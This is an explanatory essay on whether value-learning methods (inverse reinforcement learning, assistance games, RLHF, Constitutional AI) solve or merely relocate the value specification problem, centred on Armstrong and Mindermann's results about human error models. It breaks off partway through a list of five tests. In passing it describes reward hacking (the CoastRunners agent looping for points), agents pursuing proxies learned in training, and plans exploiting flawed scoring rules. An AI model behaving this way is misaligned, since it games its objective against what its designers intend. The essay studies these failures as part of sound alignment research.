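# Is Relocating the Value Specification Problem Progress? The Charge, the Reply That It Proves Too Much, and How to Tell

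## What the value specification problem is and where value learning moves it

The value specification problem is the problem of stating what outcomes or conduct people want in a form a machine can use. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. In 1960, before the field had that name, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure it is the right one. Value learning is a family of methods in which the system infers what people want from evidence about them, so nobody has to write it down. Researchers disagree about whether these methods solve the problem or only move it.

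The problem is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Its designers give it a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent learns to maximize the total. Training produces a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that was rewarded for its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It learned to loop in circles, which kept the score climbing, and never finished the race. The policy was excellent by the measure of the reward function, but that function left out what the designers cared about.

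The obvious repair is a bonus for finishing, and in a racing game that may well be enough. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why such repairs are not enough when the task is large and the agent is capable. A strong optimiser pushes whatever the objective function counts towards an extreme, and sets whatever the function omits to any value that helps. If the designers forbid one route to a bad result, the agent's incentive is unchanged, and it takes the nearest route still open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, concluded more generally in its technical research agenda that nobody could plausibly write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for a simple task, because intentions are vague and depend on context.

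In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah requires a solution only to define the behaviour people want. It does not have to compute that behaviour efficiently, and it may use infinite computing power or any number of queries to a human. This makes for a clean test, because faster chips and more data will not fix a method that cannot define what people want even with unlimited resources.

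### Specifying values and acting on them

A correct specification would not by itself make a system act on it. Soares compares this to humans and natural selection. People who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction do not give up contraceptives, because understanding the process that made them does not make them want to serve it. A machine could likewise work out exactly what its operators meant and pursue something else, unless its designers had built it to care about what the operators meant.

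Researchers often call the two halves outer and inner alignment. *The alignment problem*, a chapter of an online introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, defines them in reinforcement-learning terms. Outer alignment holds when the reward function's rewards agree with what people want. Inner alignment holds when the agent's estimate of how good a plan is agrees with the reward the plan would earn. CoastRunners was an outer alignment failure. An inner alignment failure would be an agent that trained under a faultless reward function but came to value something that only happened to accompany reward during training.

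The relocation charge concerns the outer half. The worry that a value learner might discover what people want and then ignore it is a separate objection, and answering it fully would not answer the charge. Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), criticizes the division between inner and outer alignment as a plan of work in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023). Under that plan, designers capture what they want in a loss function (the quantity that training reduces), train the AI with it, and get the AI to care about that objective alone. Turner thinks each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, designers may not need a complete specification, which would remove part of what the charge is aimed at. Stating the charge still requires the distinction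 between inner and outer alignment.

### Four indirect methods

Writing a rule that picks out cats in pictures is implausibly difficult, but a system can learn to recognize them from examples. Soares and MIRI both use this comparison to motivate value learning, which gives a machine material to learn values from when describing them directly fails. But MIRI also warns in its agenda that building a training set that covers every relevant dimension of human value is "difficult for the same reason that specifying human value directly is difficult". How serious this problem is depends on the material, which differs considerably among the four methods that Spizzirri (2025) treats as dominant in *The Specification Trap*.

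Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a record of human behaviour to a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. A reward function is usually far more compact than a policy that copies the behaviour directly, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 in a passage that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes. It can also carry over to new environments and let the machine outdo the person it learned from. However, many reward functions explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues note in their review of the field in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For example, a function that gives zero everywhere explains any behaviour. Algorithms therefore add a further criterion for choosing among the candidates.

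People also make mistakes, so the algorithm needs a model of how their preferences lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the planner: the map from a person's reward function to their policy, including every bias and mistake. A popular assumption is that the planner is "noisily rational", meaning that a person picks a course of action with probability proportional to exp(λ × value). Here the single number λ represents all human error by setting how reliable the person is. At λ = 0 people act at random and their behaviour reveals nothing about their values, and as λ grows they approach perfect rationality. People must therefore supply an error model as well as demonstrations. This model is an assumption about how behaviour departs from what would best serve human values, and Armstrong and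 Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot establish it. People must also find a demonstrator who has the goal right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective, and shows that no number of further demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the functions she might have and updates it as she acts. This avoids a problem with the older method, in which a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning might end up wanting coffee itself. In the game, its objective is always to maximise her reward function,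 and it gets better at this as it learns.

In their worked example, a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each item when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. The robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely. If it sees her make two staples, it infers that θ is below 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, which have an expected worth of 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. This inference depends on the robot having her thresholds right. If she made staples out of habit, whatever her θ, her choice would carry no information about θ, and the robot should make 50 of each.

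The human has a reason to teach the robot. At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples, and two of them are worth 1.02 to her, against 1.00 for one of each. But making two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while making one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by making one of each and giving up the 0.02. So a person will behave differently when a robot is watching than when she is alone, and the robot's model of her has to allow for that.

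People must supply a set of possible goals, a starting distribution over them, and a model of how a human with a given goal would act. The set of goals can be enormous. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles an environment with about 10<sup>400</sup> of them, compared with around ten or fewer in a few earlier studies. The model of the human is harder to dismiss because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises, what the robot learns from one action depends on the human's entire policy. Even the setting of λ matters. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it assumed the human was moderately reliable. It learned nothing from her when λ was too low, while too high a λ meant that too many different goals led to the same predicted path.

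Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements, whereas the previous methods use their actions. Raters see two outputs from a language model and pick the better one. Designers then fit a reward model, a program that predicts the raters' picks, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The usual fitting rule sets the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B at 1/(1 + e<sup>r(B) − r(A)</sup>), where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. This rule applies the noisy-rationality assumption to raters, treating their errors as random slips that become rarer as the difference in quality grows. Someone also has to choose the raters and write their instructions. Those instructions usually contain only thin principles, according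 to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which leaves much of the content to the raters. When raters disagree, the designers have to combine their views into one score, and Spizzirri notes that in practice they take a majority or an average.

Training on written principles, which the AI company Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI, removes most of the human raters. People write a list of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own outputs using them. In later training, a language model also provides the reward by scoring outputs against the principles, which replaces the raters' picks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) identifies this as the main difference from human feedback. In the original design, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, human feedback enters only through the principles. People must therefore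 supply the text and have a model that reads it as they meant it. Spizzirri gives the example of a constitution that asks for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Some requests make the two conflict, the text does not settle which should win, and the model ends up with a weighting from training that nobody wrote down. Who writes the text is also a choice. Usually the designers do, but in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, they pick an outside body for its representativeness, and that body chooses the principles.

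### The charge and the two replies

The relocation charge is that value learning methods move the value specification problem into another component without solving it. That component may be an error model, a set of human judgements, or a written text together with the model that applies it. Critics say that getting this component right requires the same knowledge of human values that people could not write down in the first place.

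Gabriel argues that the question of what AI should align with "simply returns in different guises", for instance as the question of whether the data should include the behaviour of sociopaths. Spizzirri argues that the mathematics of assistance games relocates the gap between what people do and what ought to happen, because it assumes that human values fit a single utility function, which is already a judgement about values.

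Defenders reply that the relocated part is easier to get right than the original. For example, de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have a rational structure that lets a system infer some of them from others, so it can learn a lot from a limited sample of behaviour. Defenders also reply that the charge applies to every alignment proposal, since each has some component that people must get right, and so it gives no particular reason to reject value learning.

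## The strongest case for the charge: learning values requires a model of human error

The charge is strongest against inverse reinforcement learning, which moves the specification problem into a model of human error. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes this case by granting the method's users unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. They must then find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem. He thinks it is wide open, and very tough even when the person being modeled makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

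Speech is behaviour, so the table already lists what the person would answer to any question about her wishes, and what she would answer an hour later or to a different wording. Interviewing her would therefore add no information. The users still lack a rule for deciding which of these answers and actions express what she wants and which are mistakes.

### Why a perfect prediction yields only imitation

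In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one. Christiano points out that this standard stops being useful once the machine is supposed to do better than the person it learns from. Suppose a machine predicts a manager's decisions perfectly and acts on its predictions. It will make the decisions she would have made, including the ones she would come to regret. To do better than her, it needs a way to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard, and only an error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair", can provide one. By marking some of her behaviour as mistaken, the error model also marks the rest as worth keeping, so it determines every way in which the machine will act differently from her.

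Designers cannot train an error model in the usual way either. Training scores a model on its predictions, so two error models that predict the same behaviour get the same score, even if they differ greatly on which actions were mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans note in a post on the method's pitfalls that the mental processes linking rewards to actions never appear in the data.

The error models Christiano surveyed were very simple. Some added random noise to the observations, and others assumed noisy rationality. He objects that human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes shaped by evolution and do not look like rational choice plus noise. He thinks a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, if anyone found one, would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what a value learner is meant to learn. He concludes that writing down a model of human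 imperfections is unlikely to be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. If he is right, designers who turned to value learning because they could not write down human values now need a model of human error, which they cannot write down either.

Christiano concedes that the method works in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another. He expects it to fail for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because those decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain. He also allows that inverse reinforcement learning in simple domains could become part of a larger solution, though he thinks that would take new ideas.

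He also doesn't expect ordinary progress in AI to close the gap. He thinks it will probably produce systems that predict people well and match experts, which the easy goal inference problem already takes as given. Progress in cognitive science might give an answer, but he thinks it more likely that researchers will learn that their question "wasn't well defined". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives some reasons to take that possibility seriously. It argues against treating human behaviour as approximately maximising expected utility, because people have limited cognitive resources, hold values that no common scale can measure, and construct their preferences. If people partly construct their preferences as they go, the lookup table may not contain a single set of wants to find.

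### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Christiano's argument leaves open the possibility of learning the errors and the values together from the same data, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this cannot work without further assumptions. In their notation, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). The pair (p, R) is compatible with a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of pursuing them would behave exactly as she does. Like Christiano, they give the machine the whole policy, so further observation would add no information. The machine must pick the right pair from all the compatible ones.

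Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets her smoking. They warn that a model could predict her behavior very well and still fail to identify what she values.

Most people would say that she values her health but is short-sighted. Evans and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how strongly she discounts. Suppose k = 1 and an evening's smoking gives her 10 units of pleasure at once and does 18 units of harm a day later. (Real harm takes longer, but this keeps the arithmetic short.) Tonight the harm counts for 18/2 = 9, which is less than 10, so she smokes. When she thinks about tomorrow evening, the pleasure is one day off and counts for 5, while the harm is two days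 off and counts for 6, so she plans to stop tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the pleasure is immediate again, so she smokes. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) cites plans to quit smoking tomorrow as an example of how people depart from the rational-actor model.

This pair fits her behaviour, but so does any other reward function when paired with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their Theorem 1 that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. They let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Suppose someone claims that the smoker really wants to own as many umbrellas as possible. If we pair that reward function with a planner that returns her actual behaviour whatever she wants, the pair predicts every cigarette and every broken promise to quit. Her behaviour therefore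 can't rule the claim out, even though it is absurd as psychology.

The same difficulty appears when the machine reasons with probabilities. To learn from the fact that she smokes, it needs the probability that she would smoke if she valued her health. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is undefined until someone specifies how probable each planner is. Suppose the only possible planners are far-sighted and short-sighted, and she mainly values either her health or smoking. If she values smoking, she smokes under either planner. If she values her health, she smokes only if she is short-sighted. A machine that starts with even odds between the two values, and assumes that 90 per cent of people are short-sighted, will calculate a 47 per cent probability that she values her health after observing that she smokes. If it assumes that only 10 per cent are short-sighted, that probability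 will be 9 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

### What ignorance of the reward function can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann also rule out a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. They use a bound on regret, which is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy the machine follows. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved the bound in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. For any policy the machine could choose, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

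The smoker example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a machine decides whether she smokes tonight, with rewards between −1 and 1. One reward function gives 1 for smoking and −1 for abstaining, and its negative gives the reverse. If the machine has her smoke, its regret is 0 under the first and 2 under the second. If it flips a coin, its expected regret is 1 under each. The two regrets add up to 2 whatever it does, so at least one of them must be at least half of that. The same reasoning applies generally, because negating a reward function only flips the sign of each policy's value. The regrets under a reward function and its negative therefore always add up to the gap in value between the best and worst policies.

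In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal", which is stronger than the bound itself. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, thought the part on regret contained little new because Everitt's theorem already covered it. The reviewer advised them to focus on showing that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

### Five explanations of one smoker

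Results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, usually stop being an obstacle once the learner prefers simple hypotheses to complicated ones. Occam's razor therefore seems like it should rule out the umbrella theory. To show that this preference for simplicity is not enough, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that fit any policy and are very simple to build from that policy.

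One pairs the indifferent planner from the proof of Theorem 1 with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another pairs a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The third reverses both signs, pairing an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else.

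Reversing the signs in the sensible explanation also gives an explanation that fits. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that negates its reward function and then acts as p would. If (p, R) fits a person, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. All five pairs in the table below predict the same behaviour from the smoker.

| Planner | What the smoker wants | What a machine serving that want would do |
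|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Health more than the pleasure of smoking | Help her stop |
| Greedy | To do whatever she in fact does | Copy her, cigarettes included |
| Anti-greedy | To do anything except what she in fact does | Stop her smoking, and also stop her doing everything else she does |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Treat all outcomes as equally good |
| Short-sighted, with the sign reversed | Illness, and no pleasure | Keep her smoking and look for ways to make her sicker |

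The greedy pair amounts to Christiano's imitation again, since a machine that serves it cannot improve on her in any respect. The anti-greedy pair is more dangerous, because its error is easier to miss. Anyone who checked only the machine's attitude to cigarettes would approve of it, and might not learn that it also opposed her eating breakfast until it stopped her.

Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that, even with the sensible pair, a machine serving an imperfectly rational person gains by overriding her behaviour, if only to turn her into a perfect maximiser of her own reward function. A machine that was certain the smoker valued her health would gain by taking the decision about smoking away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination, which might count against overriding her.

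### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for the smoker's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Adding a short instruction, perhaps 50 bits, that applies the planner to the reward function turns any compatible pair into a program for that policy. The pair must therefore take at least 999,950 bits, because otherwise the combined program would be shorter than 1,000,000 bits.

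The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum. A program for the indifferent pair needs only the program for her policy, plus perhaps 100 bits to wrap it in a planner that ignores its input and to add the zero function. That makes 1,000,100 bits at most, so no compatible pair can be more than 150 bits simpler. The greedy pair needs a short wrapper that checks whether an action matches the policy and a short search for the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds two sign changes to these.

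The pair with the opposite reward needs even less argument. However complex the sensible explanation is, a program can turn it into its opposite by adding the two minus signs. So if a search for simple explanations comes close to the truth about the smoker, it also comes close to the theory that she wants to be ill.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time, but the indifferent pair still counts as simple because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. (So do the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, if planners can read the reward function's code.) Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is trivially simple. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still allow hybrids,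 such as one that treats the smoker as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

### What they prove and what they argue

These results place the degenerate pairs within a constant of the minimum, but the sensible pair could itself be at the minimum, so they do not yet show that a simplicity prior would choose a degenerate pair over the sensible one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If the sensible pair were 150 bits shorter than the indifferent one, it would be 2<sup>150</sup> times as probable. The NIPS reviewer made a related complaint about the draft, that the constant could be large and that the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it.

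To close the gap, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be well above the minimum. They state this as Conjecture 9 and support it with three mostly qualitative arguments rather than a proof. A proof would need a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair, and they think such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

They begin with how much detail a reasonable pair must contain. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of human error must include how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is not enough on its own, because a policy that displays all these biases is also very complex. It must also be shown that the pair needs information the policy does not contain.

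Their evidence about disagreement bears on that more directly. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People differ over which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Two observers could share the smoker's complete lookup table and still disagree about whether her smoking is a mistake, which suggests that they are adding something not in the table. This does not prove that the simplest account would be wrong. Their remaining argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for separating wants from errors. They call this indicative but not a proof.

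After reading the reply, the reviewer found the defence of the complexity assumption convincing. The reviewer also expected the central claim to hold, but had asked for more rigorous support. That seems a fair summary of the conjecture's current status.

A more general objection is that the same construction would discredit Occam's razor in physics. A physicist could propose empty initial conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, and this would be nearly as simple as the simplest theory that fits. *bias in rationality is much worse than noise* concedes that most radical scepticism of this sort doesn't matter in practice, but treats preferences as an exception because, it argues, simplicity does not help there and errors do matter. Whether simplicity helps, however, is the point in dispute. A better reply is that the choice between the five explanations of the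 smoker matters once a machine has to act on her behalf. All five predict her behaviour equally well, but the choice determines whether the machine helps her quit or makes her ill.

The results also depend on the language in which the programs are written. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim is false in some languages, such as one that encodes the sensible pair as "0" and gives every other pair an enormously long description. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the degenerate pairs are short, and say that what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open problem. This limits the theorem but does little to help defenders of value learning, since anyone who picked a language because it made the right account of human error short would have put that account in by hand.

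### How much has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs normative assumptions, about what people value or what counts as rational, that observation alone cannot supply. Their theorem does not establish how large those assumptions must be. They write that the result is "no reason for despair", and hope that some minimal assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data. They are encouraged that people can read one another's preferences, which must mean that people already share such assumptions.

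Armstrong and a commenter discussed how minimal the assumptions could be in the comments on an earlier post in which Armstrong set out the result. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich with it, when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this single choice, taken as an example of what he wanted, was enough to discard the anti-rational explanations, and that a few more natural constraints might discard most of the harmful ones. Armstrong agreed that any particular pair is easy to exclude. But he thought a vast number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that anyone who kept adding examples until only the right one was left would be "hand-crafting" the reward function in full. The commenter replied that each test removes large groups of bad candidates at once. Neither had a measure of how much would be left, and Armstrong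 said he would need to see the constraints written out before he had any confidence in them.

In at least one restricted setting, the assumption can be weaker than perfect rationality. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies a person who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Her preferences are how she trades off one kind of mistake against the other. When the decisions are uncertain enough, a learner can identify that trade-off exactly without assuming that she decides optimally. This setting is much simpler than designing a city, but the result shows that how strong the assumption must be depends on the problem.

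Designers could also look for evidence inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. The calculations behind them differ, so someone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell them apart. But that reader would need to know which part of the algorithm represents the probability of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

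The smoker shows how much a machine can infer from a modest assumption about how people plan. Suppose designers allow only hyperbolic planners, keep the pleasure of smoking at 10 units and leave the harm H and the discount rate k unknown. Because she smokes tonight, H/(1 + k) must be less than 10. Because she sincerely plans to abstain tomorrow, H/(1 + 2k) must be more than 10/(1 + k). If k were 0, H would have to be both below and above 10, so she cannot be a perfectly consistent planner. For every k above 0, the two conditions require H to be above 10. With k = 1, for example, H lies between 15 and 20. The machine never learns exactly how short-sighted she is, but it can conclude that smoking does her more harm than good and that it should help her stop.

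That conclusion depends on treating the discounting as part of her planner, and so as an error. Someone could instead put it in her reward function and say that she cares more about the present. Both readings predict the same behaviour, but under the second, a machine that served what she wanted at each moment would help her smoke tonight while hiding the cigarette she would smoke tomorrow. Her behaviour cannot show which reading is right, so the designers have to choose.

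## When a reduction shrinks a problem and when it renames it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a value learner needs a normative assumption, but not that the assumption is as hard to find as human values. To judge whether designers gain anything by looking for the assumption instead of the values, we need to know what counts as progress in replacing one problem with another. Computer scientists have an exact account of this kind of replacement, which they call reduction. Other fields have cases where almost everyone agrees that the replacement helped.

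### What a reduction proves

To reduce problem A to problem B is to show that solving B would be enough to solve A. The lecture notes *12.5.2 Polynomial Reductions* give a standard version, in which A reduces to B if an algorithm could solve A in polynomial time, supposing it could solve any instance of B in a single step. Polynomial time, the usual stand-in for "fast enough", means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The reduction does not show that anyone can actually solve B.

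Finding the area of a straight-sided figure reduces to finding the areas of triangles, because anyone can cut the figure into triangles and add up their areas. This is useful because schoolchildren know how to find the area of a triangle. Checking whether a number is even reduces to factoring it, because anyone who has the prime factors can look for a 2. This reduction is just as valid, but it would be foolish to use it, because the last digit already gives the answer and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits.

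Sometimes nobody knows whether B is easy. Deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given distance reduces to deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and the second problem also reduces to the first. Researchers have linked thousands of problems this way, so a fast method for any one of them would solve them all. Decades of reductions have not shown whether such a method exists. Most researchers think it doesn't, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that this is still a conjecture.

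A reduction from A to B supports two conclusions. If B is easy, so is A, and if A is hard, so is B. Complexity theorists often use the second to show that a new problem is at least as hard as a notoriously hard one. Defenders of value learning hope to use the first. They point out that a good error model, together with enough data, would give a machine human values, so they set out to find one. Critics start from the same reduction and argue that, since specifying human values is extremely hard, finding such an error model must be too. Both inferences are valid, so the reduction cannot settle the dispute.

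A reduction can make progress even though B is always at least as hard as A, which a critic might take to rule out progress by any reduction. Triangles are "at least as hard" as other figures only in the sense that someone who can handle triangles can handle the rest. The reduction shows that the other figures were never much harder than triangles, and this helps people because they can already handle triangles.

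### Three reductions that count as progress

Someone who wants to keep a million messages secret can encrypt them all with one key, and then only has to keep the key secret. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs laid down that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design, and that its users should be able to change the key at will. A modern 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes. It has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to get through them all. (Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but cryptographers have spent decades looking for one.)

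Encryption still requires secrecy, since a thief who gets the key can read everything, but guarding 16 bytes is much easier than guarding a million messages. An owner who suspects a theft can also switch to a new key for future messages, while a cipher that depends on a secret design is useless once the design is known.

Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step, similarly reduce how much a reader has to trust. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. It relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99 per cent certain of it but could not check all of it. Hales and his collaborators then rewrote the proof for two proof assistants and finished in 2014. One of these, HOL Light, checks every step with a kernel of about 400 lines of code, which contains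 ten basic rules of inference, so mistakes in the rest of the program cannot let a false theorem through. A reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust Hales, the referees or the software that found the steps.

The reader still has to check that the formal statement defines "packing" and "density" as mathematicians intended, because the kernel establishes only that the statement follows from the axioms. This is a specification problem too, but a far smaller task than checking the whole proof.

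The third case comes from the philosophy of mind. According to an old objection, psychologists who explain vision by an image inside the head need a little person, a homunculus, to look at it, and that person would need another one inside his own head. Daniel Dennett replied in *Brainstorms* (1978) that this is a problem only if the inner agent has all the abilities it is supposed to explain. A psychologist might explain an intelligent person by a committee of agents, each more ignorant and narrow-minded than the person, and explain each of those by a committee of duller ones. The explanation can stop at agents so simple that a machine could replace them, and Dennett counted this as progress. For example, a committee might recognise an apple even though none of its agents knows what an apple is. One group might compare the brightness of neighbouring points, another might find edges where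 those comparisons line up, and another might join the edges into outlines.

### Three moves that critics reject

In *Passing the Recursive Buck* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an explanation that moves a problem without shrinking it. Someone runs into a burning orphanage to save a child and later wonders what made her do it. She thinks empathy alone did not force her, because she would have let the orphanage burn if she had needed to disarm a nuclear weapon next door. Fear certainly did not force her, and she could have ignored her duty. She concludes that some further self looked over these motives and chose among them. But that self has every ability she was trying to explain, so she still has to explain how it chose.

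Yudkowsky describes this as explaining one black box with another. He answers that the motives together are the person, and that her choice was empathy and duty outweighing fear. He treats vision much as Dennett does. Anyone who knows even a little about how the visual cortex processes signals from the eye can see that it does not need a second visual cortex to watch the first.

Turner objects that inner and outer alignment replace the original problem with harder ones. An agent that cares only about the score its plans receive will look for plans that score well by mistake, so designers need a scoring rule that can withstand a search by something cleverer than they are. Turner is 95 per cent confident that any such rule will give high scores to some plans that have nothing to do with what it was meant to measure. He also notes that researchers have failed to find a safe scoring rule even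 for making diamonds or copying a strawberry. If the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, these simple goals should have been much easier. He infers that requiring a rule that nobody can fool itself makes the problem much harder, whatever the goal.

Turner thinks designers can avoid that difficulty, because training only has to shape what an agent cares about, and the training signal does not have to resemble the values it produces. He says humans acquired human values without being trained to pursue a scoring rule of this kind. If he is right, splitting alignment into inner and outer halves makes the problem harder than it needs to be.

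Turner's evidence does not quite show that solving the two halves is harder than solving the whole problem. The failures with diamonds and strawberries suggest that the scoring rule is very hard to find, but they do not show that shaping an agent's values directly is any easier. The human example shows that such values can arise without the scoring rule, but nobody chose those values in advance, as designers would have to. Turner also says that he does not object equally to every split that researchers have called inner and outer. He does give designers a good reason to compare the two halves with other routes before committing to them.

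The remaining case is about terminology. Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants. An AI that buys her apples because it wrongly thinks she likes them still counts as aligned, since its motive is right. Rohin Shah said this definition separates motivation from competence, and liked it because it isolates the most urgent difficulty. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that it moves problems he considers crucial and urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", which implies that they matter less. His examples were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs.

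Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai agreed that realising this would be easy but thought that helping would be much harder. He also questioned the safeguard, because what counts as irreversible or high-impact depends on values. Someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters most might need to spend all her money on stopping humanity from colonising space. For her, any other use of the money would be an irreversible loss, so an AI that does not yet know her values cannot tell which actions to avoid.

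Christiano accepted that nobody should use a definition to lower a problem's priority. He still wanted to treat the problems separately because he thought they needed different methods, and he guessed that work on steering society's values might be ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. His definition may well help researchers divide up the work, but it cannot reduce the total amount of work, because an AI that tries to help but misunderstands what people value can still do great harm. Anyone who solves alignment in Christiano's sense still has to deal with the problems on Dai's list.

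### Five tests

These cases suggest five tests for the part of a problem that a reduction moves: how large it is, whether people can detect errors in it, whether they agree on it, whether the result tolerates errors in it, and whether the chain of delegation ends.

A proposal passes the size test if everything people have to supply, written out in full, is much shorter than what it replaces. Encryption can fail this test. A one-time pad's key is a random string as long as all the messages together, and Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least that much key. The users therefore have to deliver as much secret material as they wanted to send, though they can deliver it in advance, which is why spies and diplomats used the method anyway. Short phrases can also leave a lot unstated. "Whatever a wise person would choose" is six words long, but it passes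 only if someone can write out what "wise" means without writing out the values the phrase was supposed to replace.

A proposal passes the detection test if someone who cannot solve the original problem could still discover an error in the moved part before it did serious harm. Proof kernels do fairly well. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, another proof assistant. Anyone who proves a contradiction has exposed such a bug, without needing to know anything about packing spheres. Encryption keys do well only against some errors. A wrong key is obvious at once because the message comes out as gibberish, but a key the enemy has worked out gives no sign. German forces in the Second World War changed their Enigma keys daily, but their investigations kept concluding that the machine was secure while the Allies were reading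 their messages. An error model fails this test if behaviour is the only evidence about it, since the five explanations of the smoker predict the same behaviour.

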